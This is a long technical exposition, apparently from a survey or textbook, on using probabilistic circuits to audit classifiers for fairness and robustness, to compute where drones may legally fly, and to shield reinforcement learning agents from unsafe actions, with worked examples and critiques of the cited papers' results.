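| VeriFair | Program that the tool can run | Program that generates people | Correct except with a tiny probability |
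| Justicia | Logical formula over yes-or-no features | A separate probability for each feature | Exact for those probabilities |
| Weighted model integration | Trees, forests, small networks | Tree, circuit or other structured density | Exact, but slow |

All five need someone to supply the population. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), an earlier paper on the FairSquare approach, suggests that a government agency could publish a population model, built from census data for example, and that organisations would have to check their algorithms against it. This would stop a company from choosing a population that makes its program look fair, and it would make results comparable between companies. But a bank's applicants are not a random sample of the country. If the bank's advertising attracts mostly well-off members of one group, its approval rates can be equal for the census population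 and unequal for its real applicants, or the other way round. A regulator would learn more by asking for results on both the published population and a model fitted to the bank's own applicants, with the fit to held-out records reported separately for each group.

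## Whether a classifier's decisions survive missing, uncertain or shifted inputs

A single decision can be as fragile as a parity check. Suppose the bank decides loans by applying a cutoff of 0.5 to the loan circuit's probability of approval. An applicant who leaves every question blank has a probability of 0.62, so the bank approves. That decision might change if the applicant answers a question, if the circuit's probabilities are slightly off, if applicants change their behaviour to suit the rule, or if the population drifts. An auditor can compute exactly how likely the decision is to stay the same after new answers. For uncertain probabilities and changed behaviour, published methods give a guaranteed bound on the worst case. For general drift, the newest method improves results on test data but gives no such guarantee.

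### New answers to blank questions

The same-decision probability is the probability that a decision stays the same after the decision-maker learns some more facts. Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi proposed it in 2010. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, gave the first exact algorithm for it. Write e for the known answers and h for one possible set of answers to the open questions:

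SDP = sum over h of [decision given e and h = decision given e] × P(h | e)

The bracket is 1 if the two decisions agree and 0 otherwise. For the blank loan form, four sets of answers are possible:

| Full answers | Share of applicants | Probability of approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, steady income | 0.372 | 0.832 | Approve |
| Group 1, steady income | 0.228 | 0.642 | Approve |
| Group 0, no steady income | 0.168 | 0.550 | Approve |
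| Group 1, no steady income | 0.232 | 0.309 | Refuse |

If the applicant answers both questions, the approval stands with probability 0.372 + 0.228 + 0.168 = 0.768. If the applicant reveals only income, the probability of approval becomes 0.76 or 0.41, depending on the answer, and the decision stands with probability 0.60. If the applicant reveals only the group, the probability of approval becomes 0.744 or 0.474, and the decision stands with probability 0.54. One answer is therefore more likely to overturn the decision than two. An applicant without a steady income falls below the cutoff on that fact alone, but rises back above it if they also reveal that they belong to group 0.

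The expected prediction cannot show any of this. Averaged over the possible answers, the probability of approval is 0.62 in all three cases.

A probability's distance from the cutoff is also a poor guide to whether the decision will hold. Chen and colleagues describe an intrusion alarm with four sensors and a threshold of 0.55. The probability of an intrusion is 0.60 if the two weak sensors fire and 0.74 if the two strong ones fire. Both exceed the threshold, but the same-decision probability, the chance that the decision would stay the same once the other sensors were read, is 52.97% in the weak-sensor case and 100% in the strong-sensor case. When only the weak sensors are known, the decision depends entirely on whether the strongest sensor fires. Once both strong sensors have fired, the weak ones cannot reverse it. In another of their examples, with a threshold of 0.5, the same-decision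 probability is 0.781 for a probability of 0.775 but 1 for a probability of 0.599.

The measure also depends on the cutoff, and it changes in jumps. If the bank raised its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.54, the measure would stay at 0.768. At 0.6, the bank would also refuse people in group 0 without a steady income, and the measure would fall to 0.600. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) derives properties of the measure that help in studying this sensitivity, and applies them to explaining a classifier's decisions.

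Computing the same-decision probability is PP^PP-complete for Bayesian networks in general. PP is a class of problems about whether more than half of a huge set of cases meet some condition, and in PP^PP, checking each case can itself be a PP problem. Here, each case is one possible set of answers to the open questions, and checking it takes a conditional query. A smooth and decomposable circuit makes each check fast, but 20 open yes-or-no questions still leave about a million checks. The sum over answers can't be moved inward through the circuit, as it can for a marginal, because the cutoff applies to all the answers at once. Chen and colleagues found the problem intractable even for naive Bayes models. Their exact algorithm handled some synthetic networks with as many as 100 variables.

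### Dropping a question for everyone

A bank might want to remove a question from its form for good. Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, measure what this does to its decisions with the expected classification agreement. It is the probability that the original classifier, with all its features f and its cutoff, makes the same decision as a trimmed one with fewer features f′ and possibly a new cutoff:

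ECA = sum over f of [decision on f = trimmed decision on f′] × P(f)

If the bank drops the group question and keeps its cutoff, its decisions change only for people in group 0 without a steady income, so the agreement with the original classifier is 1 − 0.168 = 0.832. If it drops the income question instead, the agreement is 0.772, barely higher than the 0.768 it would get by approving everyone.

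An auditor should always make that last comparison. Choi and Van den Broeck give the example of a quiz on a hard subject, which an instructor expects 10% of students to know. The instructor passes anyone with at least a 7% chance of knowing it. Removing the easy question and adjusting the cutoff preserves the result for 91% of students. Removing the most informative question and setting the cutoff at 0.30 fails everybody, since the best possible answers to the other two questions give a probability of only 0.25. The agreement is still 73%, because the full quiz fails 73% of students. (The paper gives 68%, but 73% follows from its own probabilities.)

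Choi's conference poster *Probabilistic Reasoning for Robust and Fair Decision Making* states that expected classification agreement is also PP^PP-complete. Choi's thesis gives an algorithm that computes it in one pass through a deterministic circuit with a special vtree. The circuit has to split first on the features that the trimmed classifier keeps, then on those it drops, and then on the class. Each node stores the probability of the favourable class and the probability that the full classifier decides favourably. Nodes higher up also store the probability that the two classifiers agree.

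The loan circuit is not deterministic, so an auditor would have to rebuild it to split on income, then group, then the decision. To test dropping the group question, the pass works upward:

- Below "no steady income", 42% of people are in group 0 and have a probability of 0.550. The other 58% are in group 1 and have 0.309. The full classifier therefore approves 42%. The trimmed one sees the average, 0.410, and refuses everyone, so the two agree on 58%.
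- Below "steady income", both groups are above 0.5 and so is their average, 0.76. The two classifiers agree on everyone.
- At the root, the agreement is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.832.

The result is exact and takes time linear in the size of the circuit, but the circuit can be very large. Sets of answers can share a node only if they lead to the same distribution over the class, so a classifier with 30 yes-or-no features might need a billion nodes. The order of the splits also depends on which questions the bank keeps, so a circuit built to test dropping the group question generally can't be used to test dropping income.

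Choi and Van den Broeck find the best trimming within a budget by branch and bound over sets of features, as in the search for discrimination patterns. The upper bound comes from a hypothetical classifier that, for each combination of values of the kept features, makes the decision the original would make more often. For a naive Bayes classifier allowed to keep a third of its 16 features, the search took 408 seconds on average, compared with 819 for an older exhaustive method with a fixed cutoff. With 19 features, the search took 73 minutes and the older method ran out of time.

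They also compared trimming for agreement with trimming for accuracy on two medical data sets, keeping half the features:

| Data | Features chosen for | Agreement on test data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | Agreement | 0.986 | 0.712 |
| Pima | Accuracy | 0.945 | 0.726 |
| Heart | Agreement | 0.925 | 0.849 |
| Heart | Accuracy | 0.906 | 0.793 |

Agreement measured on the model carried over to real records in both cases. The accuracies are less informative. The heart figures look like fractions of 53 test records, which would make the gap of 0.056 a difference of three people. Agreement with the full classifier is also no advantage if that classifier is poor, and on Pima about 21% of the candidate feature sets had a higher average accuracy than the full classifier.

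### Probabilities known only within a range

All these figures depend on the circuit's weights being accurate. In the loan circuit, Part A makes up 60% of applicants. If its true share were 64%, the probability of approval for someone in group 1 with no stated income would rise from 0.474 to 0.503, and the bank would approve instead of refusing. Few data sets could rule out a four-percentage-point error in the size of a hidden cluster.

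A credal model replaces each exact probability with a set of allowed values, usually a range. The auditor then asks for the highest probability of some bad event over all allowed values. Suppose Part A's share lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The overall approval rate then lies between 0.55 and 0.69, so the decision on a blank form is the same for every allowed value. The maximum is exact, and a single pass finds it whenever each sum node has its own range. At every sum node, the pass picks the allowed weights that give the highest value.

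Bayesian networks are harder because one probability can occur in many places in the compiled circuit, and it must have the same value in all of them. Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, drop this requirement. They compile the network into a circuit that splits on causes before effects, so that each sum node corresponds to one row of one of the network's probability tables. They then let the weights at each sum node vary independently within the range for that row. The relaxed problem allows everything the original did, so its maximum is an upper bound on the original maximum.

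Their own example is a disease with three strains, of which one is severe and affects at most 10% of patients. For the severe strain, a test comes out positive exactly half the time, and patients have symptoms with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The rule is to treat when the test and the symptoms agree. Wijk and colleagues want to know how often it could deny treatment to a severely ill patient:

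| Branch of the circuit | What denial requires | Symptom rate the circuit picks | Chance of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | No symptoms | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Negative test | Symptoms | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average is 0.7, and multiplying by the 10% share gives a bound of 0.07. The true maximum is 0.05, because the test is a coin flip for these patients and so disagrees with the symptoms half the time at any symptom rate. The bound is too high because the circuit used two different values for the same symptom rate.

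If the circuit split on symptoms before the test, it would have no such freedom, and the bound would be exactly 0.05. Wijk and colleagues prove more generally that the bound is exact for a network in which every probability may depend on all the variables earlier in the order. Trying several orders and keeping the lowest result therefore gives a tighter bound that is still guaranteed.

They also compute a lower bound by choosing one value for each repeated probability and improving the choices one at a time. The tests used CREPO, a benchmark of 960 queries on 377 small to moderately sized networks. The exact method ran out of memory on 192 of them. ApproxLP, an earlier approximate method, gives only lower bounds.

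| Method | Average distance from the exact answer (768 queries) | Time per query, without compiling | Average distance from the best upper bound (192 hard queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, one order | 0.0018 above | 2 ms | 0.0220 above |
| Upper bound, best of 30 orders | 0.0015 above | 209 ms | 0 |
| Lower bound | 0.0432 below | 46 ms | 0.0742 below |
| ApproxLP | 0.0523 below | 384 ms | 0.0529 below |

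The upper bounds are very tight in the cases where they can be checked. They are also more useful than lower bounds for safety claims, because a lower bound can miss the worst case. On hepar2, a 70-variable medical network combined with a decision rule, the upper bound took 4 seconds to compute after almost five minutes of compiling, while both competing methods ran out of memory. The lower bound was 0.09 below the upper bound, so the upper bound may be too high by as much as 0.09.

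The guarantee holds if the true probabilities lie in the ranges and the network has the right arrows. Ranges estimated from data may not contain all the true probabilities. With 95% confidence intervals for 100 separate probabilities, about five intervals would miss the true value on average.

### People who adapt to the rule

Sometimes a range from past data is useless because the decision rule itself changes people's behaviour. If an insurer gives a discount to drivers who take a safety class, reckless drivers will start to take it, and the class will no longer be a sign of caution. Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, treat such changes as interventions on a causal Bayesian network, whose arrows run from causes to effects. An intervention replaces the probability table of one or more variables and may also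 change which variables they depend on. They ask how likely a bad event, such as a wrong prediction, can become under any intervention on a chosen set of variables. They show that this is essentially as hard as finding the most likely values of a few variables with the others summed out, a problem that remains hard even on deterministic circuits.

Their method puts the causal model and the decision rule into one circuit:

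1. They write the network as a logical formula. They do the same for the classifier, which works for Bayesian classifiers, random forests and binarized neural networks, among others.
2. They join the two formulas and compile the result. The circuit can then give the exact probability of events that involve both, such as "predicted cost low, actual cost high".
3. For each variable open to intervention, they set its probabilities to 1 and replace the sums that split on it with maximums.
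4. One pass through the circuit gives the upper bound.

Each maximum represents an adversary who picks the worst value of the variable. The circuit must split on the variable's causes first so that the adversary can respond to them. If it has also split on other variables by then, the adversary knows more than a real person would, so the true worst case can be lower than the bound but never higher.

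A second algorithm gives a lower bound. It starts from some intervention, improves one row of a probability table at a time, and stops when no change to a single row helps. An auditor can show the resulting intervention to the insurer.

Wang and colleagues applied this to a standard benchmark network about car insurance, with a naive Bayes classifier that predicts whether a claim's medical cost will exceed $1,000. Under the original model, the classifier wrongly predicts a low cost for 2.5% of customers. The upper bounds were:

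| What customers can change | Wrongly predicted low cost | Actual high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Make and model | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning in the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The second row shows a flaw in the classifier, which predicts a low cost for anyone without a driving history. A customer who can hide theirs therefore always gets the better prediction. In the cushioning row, since the classifier doesn't use cushioning as an input, errors become more common only because worse cushioning leads to more expensive injuries.

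That row also shows that the bound is too pessimistic to use as a forecast. Customers want low premiums, but few would make their cars more dangerous to make an insurer's prediction wrong. The 13.9% is an upper limit for planning, and a model of what customers gain from each change would probably give a much lower figure.

The bounds were tight in other tests. The largest gap between upper and lower bound was 0.0158, for an intervention on six variables of the insurance network with about 10^36 possible versions. On hepar2, with a 12-input classifier, the two bounds agreed to every published digit for all three intervention sets, so the answer is effectively exact. The main computational burden is the requirement to split on causes first. It increased the hepar2 circuit from 8 million to 123 million edges, and the circuit for win95pts, another benchmark network, from 1.2 million to 52 million.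 Compiling still took less than 80 seconds in each case.

### A population that drifts in any direction

The bounds so far require specifying which probabilities or variables might change. Distributionally robust methods instead cover every population within some distance of the original. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change to individual records that turns one population into the other. For yes-or-no data, the change to a record can be measured by the number of answers that differ.

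Computing this distance exactly is #P-hard even for distributions with independent variables. In 2025, Ciotinga and Choi introduced a substitute called the Circuit-Wasserstein distance, which compares two circuits of matching structure node by node. At a product node, it adds up the distances between the parts. At a sum node, it finds the way to turn one set of weights into the other that minimizes the total weight moved times distance.

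In the loan circuit, Parts A and B differ by 0.4 in the probability of group 1, by 0.5 for steady income and by 0.7 for approval, so moving an applicant from one part to the other changes 1.6 answers on average. Changing the mix from 60:40 to 50:50 moves a tenth of the applicants, a distance of 0.16. Raising the larger part's share from 60% to about 63.6% flips the decision for group 1, and this shift has a distance of only 0.058, or about six changed answers per hundred applicants.

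Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PETER*, use this distance to adjust a circuit after training, without any data. They make two copies of the trained circuit, a robust model and an adversary. They first adjust the adversary's weights to describe a population that the model fits badly, with a penalty for moving further than a set distance from the original circuit. They then adjust the model's weights to give records sampled from the adversary a higher probability, and alternate these steps until the result settles.

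The method computes the distance and its gradient exactly. The model's average log-probability under the adversary's population is #P-hard to compute without determinism, so the method estimates it from samples when updating the model and replaces it with an upper bound when updating the adversary. Gradient steps also may not find the worst population. The procedure therefore offers an empirical improvement but no lower bound on performance, although the paper speaks of guaranteeing strong performance within the chosen distance.

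Ciotinga and colleagues tested the method on seven binary datasets with 16 to about 1,000 variables. They flipped one, three or five values in every test record, either at random or to do the most damage. They mainly compared the method with RL-TPM, a 2022 method that trains a robust circuit from scratch and needs the training data, and scored both by log-likelihood on the test records.

| Changed answers per record | Data sets where PETER beat RL-TPM, random changes | Data sets where PETER beat RL-TPM, damaging changes |
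|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 5 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

According to the paper, PETER wins on most of the damaged test sets, but the count is 10 of 21. The paper gives a plausible explanation for the cases where PETER loses. The Circuit-Wasserstein distance can be larger than the true Wasserstein distance, so the same nominal limit confines PETER's adversary to a smaller set of populations.

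PETER did better than the original circuit on all 21 damaged test sets and on 15 of the 21 test sets with random changes. But it fit unchanged data worse, sometimes by a lot. On the smallest data set, the log-likelihood of unchanged records fell from −6.09 to −9.90 at the largest setting, so a typical record became about 45 times less probable. Across the seven data sets, the loss in log-likelihood at that setting ranged from 0.38 to 4.33.

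The damaging changes were also chosen to hurt the original circuit. An attacker who targeted the adjusted circuit would do at least as much harm to it, and probably more. A circuit that fits drifted data better should give better probabilities, but these scores don't measure whether an approval at a cutoff of 0.5 survives the drift. If the circuit was compiled from the bank's own model, an auditor has a further reason not to adjust its weights, since the adjusted circuit would no longer describe that model.

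### Robustness to a changed group

An auditor can also ask how far a prediction moves when only a sensitive attribute changes. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak describe their 2025 workshop paper, *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, as the first attempt to apply robust probabilistic methods to fairness. Their fairness robustness level is the largest change in a person's predicted probability over all possible values of the private features, with the public features fixed, so a high level means a fragile prediction, despite the name.

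In the loan circuit, the level is 0.832 − 0.642 = 0.19 for people with a steady income and 0.550 − 0.309 = 0.241 for people without one. Each level is the sum of the two discrimination scores for disclosing the group at that income, because the probability without the group lies between the two probabilities with it. Changing the group changes the decision only for people without a steady income.

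The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of private features. Antonucci and colleagues turn the problem into a search for the most probable completion in a second graphical model, which gives the same exact value. The advantage over trying every combination grew quickly as they treated more features as private, up to 11.

Antonucci and colleagues used the measure to test whether fragile predictions are also less accurate. They learned Bayesian networks from 14 data sets common in fairness research, including Adult and COMPAS. Accuracy declined as the level rose, though less clearly on the data sets where the networks predicted poorly. On eight of the 14, the learned networks always made the private features irrelevant to the prediction, so the level was zero for everyone. They retrained these networks, forcing a link between the outcome and every feature, so the results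 for those eight data sets come from models that the learning method had not chosen.

Some of the correlation is probably arithmetic. If switching the group tripled everyone's odds of a favourable outcome, a probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.75, while one of 0.95 would rise only to 0.98. Predictions near 0.50 are the ones most often wrong, so fragile predictions would be less accurate even if the group changed everyone's odds by the same factor.

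Antonucci and colleagues suggest keeping the standard model for robust cases and sending only the fragile ones to a model with fairness constraints. That could work whatever the reason for the correlation, but they have not tested it. The method also requires complete descriptions and discrete features. They propose probabilistic circuits as a possible replacement for the Bayesian networks in an extension to group fairness, where their shortcut no longer applies.

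## Computing the probability that a drone flight or an agent's action is allowed

The fairness and robustness checks so far concern decisions about people. Operators of drones and self-driving cars need a similar calculation of how likely a planned move is to break a rule, given an inaccurate map and imperfect sensors. If they write the rules as logic and attach a probability to each uncertain fact, they can compute this with a marginal query on a circuit compiled from the rules. Researchers have used this method to map where drones may fly and to make learning agents safer, and some chatbot filters use the same approach.

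### From a rule to a number

A program in ProbLog, a programming language from 2007, consists of facts with probabilities and if-then rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that accelerates with probability 0.5 and whose sensors put the probability of an obstacle in front at 0.8. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, and the car is safe if it doesn't crash. We add an invented rule that if the road is wet and there is an obstacle in front, the car skids into it with probability 0.5, whatever the car does. The road is wet with probability 0.4.

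Getting from the program to the probability of "safe" takes four steps:

1. The solver grounds the program, which means replacing each variable in a rule with the objects it can stand for. A rule such as "moving into an occupied cell is unsafe" becomes four rules, one for each neighbouring cell. The two rules about the car already name their objects.
2. It writes the program as one logical formula. Each uncertain rule gets a coin, an extra fact that is true with the rule's probability. The car crashes if there is an obstacle and either the car accelerates and coin 1 is true, or the road is wet and coin 2 is true.
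3. A knowledge compiler turns the formula into a circuit.
4. One pass through the circuit gives the probability.

The pass computes a weighted model count. A world is one way of making every fact true or false, and

P(safe) = sum over the worlds in which "safe" holds of [product of p over the true facts] × [product of (1 − p) over the false facts]

The car example has five yes-or-no facts (obstacle, acceleration, wet road and two coins) and therefore 32 worlds. The circuit avoids listing them. Both rules depend on the obstacle, so the compiler can split on it first. Without an obstacle, the car is safe. With one, it is safe if neither rule causes a crash, and these two conditions share no facts, so a product node can multiply them:

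P(safe) = 0.2 + 0.8 × [0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5] × [0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6] = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.552

The first bracket covers accelerating without a crash and not accelerating. The second covers a wet road without a skid and a dry road. For the probability of safety given that the car accelerates, the pass keeps only the terms with acceleration and divides by their total probability:

P(safe | accelerate) = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.132 / 0.5 = 0.264

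With only the published rule, the result is 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28, as in the paper. Computing each rule's chance of no crash separately and multiplying them gives 0.28 × 0.84 = 0.235, which is too low because it treats the obstacle in one rule as independent of the obstacle in the other.

Compiling the circuit takes the most computation, but new sensor readings change only the numbers at the input nodes, so the car can reuse the same circuit at every moment.

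### Where a drone may fly

Probabilistic Mission Design, or ProMis, applies this to airspace rules. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Honda Research Institute Europe introduced it in *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2024). It computes the probability that a drone meets all the rules at each point of a flight area, which gives a map that a pilot can read and a route planner can search.

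The rules mostly concern whether a point lies over a feature, such as a park, and how far it is from one, such as a road. ProMis gets both from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and allows for errors in it. It makes 50 copies of the map and shifts every feature in each copy by a small random amount. It estimates the probability that a point lies over a park as the share of copies in which it does. It models the point's distance to the nearest road as a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the 50 distances.

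Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, give a rule with two alternatives. A drone may be at a point if nothing on the ground has changed recently and the nearest building is more than 50 metres away, or if the point lies over a park and within 15 metres of a primary road. With invented numbers for one point:

| Condition | What is known | Probability |
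|---|---|---|
| No recent change | A neural network puts the probability of change at 0.15 | 0.850 |
| More than 50 m from a building | Mean distance 52 m, standard deviation 2 m | 0.841 |
| Over a park | True on 30 of the 50 maps | 0.600 |
| Within 15 m of a primary road | Mean distance 12 m, standard deviation 3 m | 0.841 |

The first alternative holds with probability 0.85 × 0.841 = 0.715 and the second with 0.6 × 0.841 = 0.505. At least one holds with probability 1 − 0.285 × 0.495 = 0.859.

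Combining the conditions is exact, but several of the numbers that go into it are not:

- The distributions come from sampled maps. With 50 maps, the 0.6 for the park has a standard error of about 0.07, which would move the final 0.859 by about 0.017.
- The probability that a distance is below a threshold follows from a formula and is exact for the fitted normal distribution. The true distance can't be normally distributed close to a road, because it can't be negative.
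- Arithmetic on several uncertain quantities has no such formula, so ProMis samples. An example is the check that the battery will last for the return flight, which multiplies an uncertain distance by an uncertain rate of discharge.
- ProMis computes the result on a grid and interpolates between the grid points.

Kohaut and colleagues applied the same program to a city park, a bay on the Baltic Sea, a road junction and a railway line. They also added a neural network that compares satellite images from two dates. It missed some construction sites but found a building that wasn't on OpenStreetMap. The experiments measured running times and the error from coarse grids. They didn't compare the probabilities with surveyed maps or an aviation authority's decisions, so they don't show whether a point marked 0.9 is legal nine times out of ten.

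The probability also depends on exactly how someone wrote the rules. In the 2024 program, a flight needs a permit for the place, a line of sight to the pilot and enough battery to return. The 2025 program has a semicolon between the line of sight and the permit, which means "or" in ProbLog. If the permit condition holds with probability 0.5, the line of sight with 0.9 and the rest for certain, the 2024 version gives 0.45 and the 2025 version 0.95. The change may be deliberate, but the output would not reveal a mistake. The 2025 program also models battery use per metre as a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and spread 0.2, which implies at least a 31% chance that flying charges the battery.

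Kohaut and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek, write such programs from a pilot's description. The ProbLog compiler rejects programs with syntax errors but accepts syntactically correct ones with the wrong meaning. To catch these, a person who knows the regulations has to read the program's rules, which is possible here because they fit on a page.

### Clearing a whole route

Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Clearance, Explanation and Optimization*, average the probability of a violation over the waypoints of a drone's route and clear the route if the average is below a threshold. They note that a long legal stretch can offset a short illegal one. Suppose a route has 1,000 waypoints five metres apart, and the probability of a violation is 0.01 at 990 of them and 1 at the other ten, a stretch of 50 metres. The average is about 0.02. They therefore suggest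 a second threshold to exclude any single step that is too risky.

Even with both thresholds, the average isn't the probability that the whole flight is legal. If each of 100 waypoints is legal with probability 0.95, the probability for the whole flight is about 0.006 when the errors are independent and can be as high as 0.95 when they all coincide. Map errors at neighbouring points are strongly related, since a misplaced road affects all of them, but ProMis computes each point separately and doesn't keep this information. An auditor could recover it by checking the whole route on each sampled map.

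Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design*, planned routes over a 13-by-13-kilometre area of Paris, two for each square kilometre, with rules that depend on altitude, time of day and the pilot's licence. They reported the share of routes rejected, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This equals the average probability of a violation along the routes:

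| Routes chosen for | Standard licence | Expanded licence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | 0.213 | 0.037 |
| Low noise | 0.188 | 0.056 |
| A balance of all aims | 0.384 | 0.075 |
| Low energy use | 0.791 | 0.112 |

With the standard licence, the quiet routes broke fewer rules than the routes chosen for compliance, possibly because the planner minimises a total along the route while clearance uses an average. A longer route can therefore have a better average despite a worse total. The system also explains a refusal by trying other settings, and it correctly identified the licence as the main obstacle. That result follows from the rules, because the expanded licence removes all of them except the minimum distance from government offices and embassies.

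### Keeping up with traffic

Recomputing a landscape used to take too long to do in flight. *Right in Time* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2026) sped it up by splitting the formula according to how often its inputs change. Roads and parks hardly change during a flight, while other drones move all the time. The system stores the result for each part and recomputes only the parts that a new reading affects. If the map-based rules hold at a point with probability 0.9 and a nearby drone lowers the chance of a safe distance from 0.99 to 0.60, one multiplication updates the combined probability from 0.891 to 0.54.

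They tested this on about 64 square kilometres of New York, with recorded ship positions and simulated drones flying at 100 kilometres an hour. On a desktop computer, the new version updated 40,000 points about ten times a second. The original ProMis took about 42 seconds per update, during which one of these drones travels almost 1.2 kilometres.

The computation is fast but approximate. The system ignores input changes of 0.003 or less. The 40,000 grid points are about 40 metres apart, and one of the rules allows flight within 35 metres of a primary road, so the legal strip along a road is less than two grid steps wide. A finer grid would take proportionally more time.

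### Shields for learning agents

A shield acts on an agent's choices, usually while the agent is still learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Traditional shields reject unsafe actions outright, so they need a yes-or-no answer about whether each action is safe. If a sensor puts the probability of fire at 0.4, such a shield treats that as "no fire".

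The probabilistic logic shield of Yang and colleagues uses the probability itself. A ProbLog program gives P(safe | s, a) for each action, and the shield changes the policy to

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a|s) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) is the average of P(safe | s, a) under the old policy. This is Bayes' rule, and π⁺ is the probability of the action given that the outcome is safe. For the car with two rules:

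| Action | Old policy | P(safe) | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.264 | 0.239 |
| Anything else | 0.5 | 0.840 | 0.761 |

The probability of safety rises from 0.552 to 0.702. Yang and colleagues prove that it can never fall. The new probability is the average of P(safe | s, a)² divided by the average of P(safe | s, a), and the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

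But the guarantee that shielding never makes a policy less safe is weak. The shield removes an action only if its probability of being safe is exactly zero. The shielded car still accelerates 24% of the time, with a 74% chance of crashing when it does. If the original policy had accelerated with probability 0.999, the shielded one would still do so with probability 0.997. If all actions are equally dangerous, the shield leaves the policy unchanged.

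Yang and colleagues therefore also use the circuit in training. Because it is differentiable, the learning algorithm can compute how each change to the policy would affect P(safe | s), and they add a penalty for unsafe policies. In 2023 they tested this on simple versions of three games: collecting stars while avoiding fires, Pacman and car racing. Compared with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that had neither a shield nor safety sensors, the shielded agent broke the rules 50.2% less often with perfect sensors and 51.3% less often with noisy ones. Averaging the paper's table of results gives 57% and 58% instead. The shielded agent earned about as much reward as PPO or slightly more. In car racing, a traditional shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors didn't register the car's momentum.

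### Wrong facts and narrow rules

The noisy sensors in these tests were neural networks trained on 2,000 to 3,000 images, with an accuracy above 99% on 100 validation examples. Even a perfect score on 100 examples is compatible with an error rate of about 3%. What matters for the shield is also more than accuracy. Under the two rules for the car,

P(safe | accelerate) = 1 − 0.92 × P(obstacle)

If an obstacle is present but the network gives it a probability of 0.02, the shield computes a 0.98 probability of safety and lets the car accelerate. The result is trustworthy only if the network is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that an obstacle is present in about 80% of the cases where it outputs 0.8. Where calibration is doubtful, an auditor can use a range of probabilities. If the probability of an obstacle is between 0.6 and 0.9, the probability of safety is between 0.172 and 0.448.

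How much depends on the rules is clearer in Chatterji and Acar (2024), *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which gives each of several agents its own shield. "Safe" here means following any norm that the designer writes down, such as cooperating. In one test, two agents on a grid can harvest plants alone for a small reward or hunt a stag together for a large one. A weak shield asks them to cooperate only when both are near a stag, and a strong one asks for it wherever they are:

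| | Stags per episode | Reward | Average probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.09 | 13.7 | |
| Weak shield | 12.8 | 68.5 | 0.96 |
| Strong shield | 77.3 | 386.9 | 0.95 |

The two shields led to very different behaviour but almost the same probability of "safe", because the paper scores each pair of agents against its own rules. A safety score of 0.95 therefore means little unless the developer also provides the rules, and scores from different rule sets aren't comparable.

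In a game where players decide whether to pay into a common fund, a shield that always chose cooperation raised rewards when the payoffs made cooperation worthwhile, and lowered them when the fund returned less than the players had paid in. Shielded agents also influenced unshielded ones if they shared parts of their neural networks. When five agents in the stag game shared all their parameters, shielding two of them was enough to raise cooperation markedly. Chatterji and Acar stress that the guarantee holds only in expectation, so individual steps can still be unsafe.

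### More than one step ahead

A shield that checks only the next action can allow a car to speed towards a traffic light that will soon turn red. Yang and colleagues tried looking further ahead in Pacman by writing the ghosts' possible moves into the program:

| Steps ahead | Circuit size | Compiling (s) | Evaluating (s) | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
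| 2 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | |

Each extra step made the agent safer, but the fourth made the circuit 45 times larger, and the paper gives no training results for it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the shield to options rather than single actions. Options are behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection". The probability that an option is safe is the product of its one-step safety probabilities, averaged over the ways the option could unfold. If an option takes ten steps and each is safe with probability 0.98, the option is safe with probability 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82. The shield then reweights options with the same formula it uses for actions.

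Computing that average exactly would require a full model of the environment, so the method estimates the average from experience. After each step, it adjusts its estimate for the current state towards the one-step probability, which it multiplies by its estimate for the rest of the option if the option continues. The circuit gives each one-step probability exactly, but the long-term probability is a learned estimate, so the proof that shielding never reduces safety holds only as far as that estimate is accurate.

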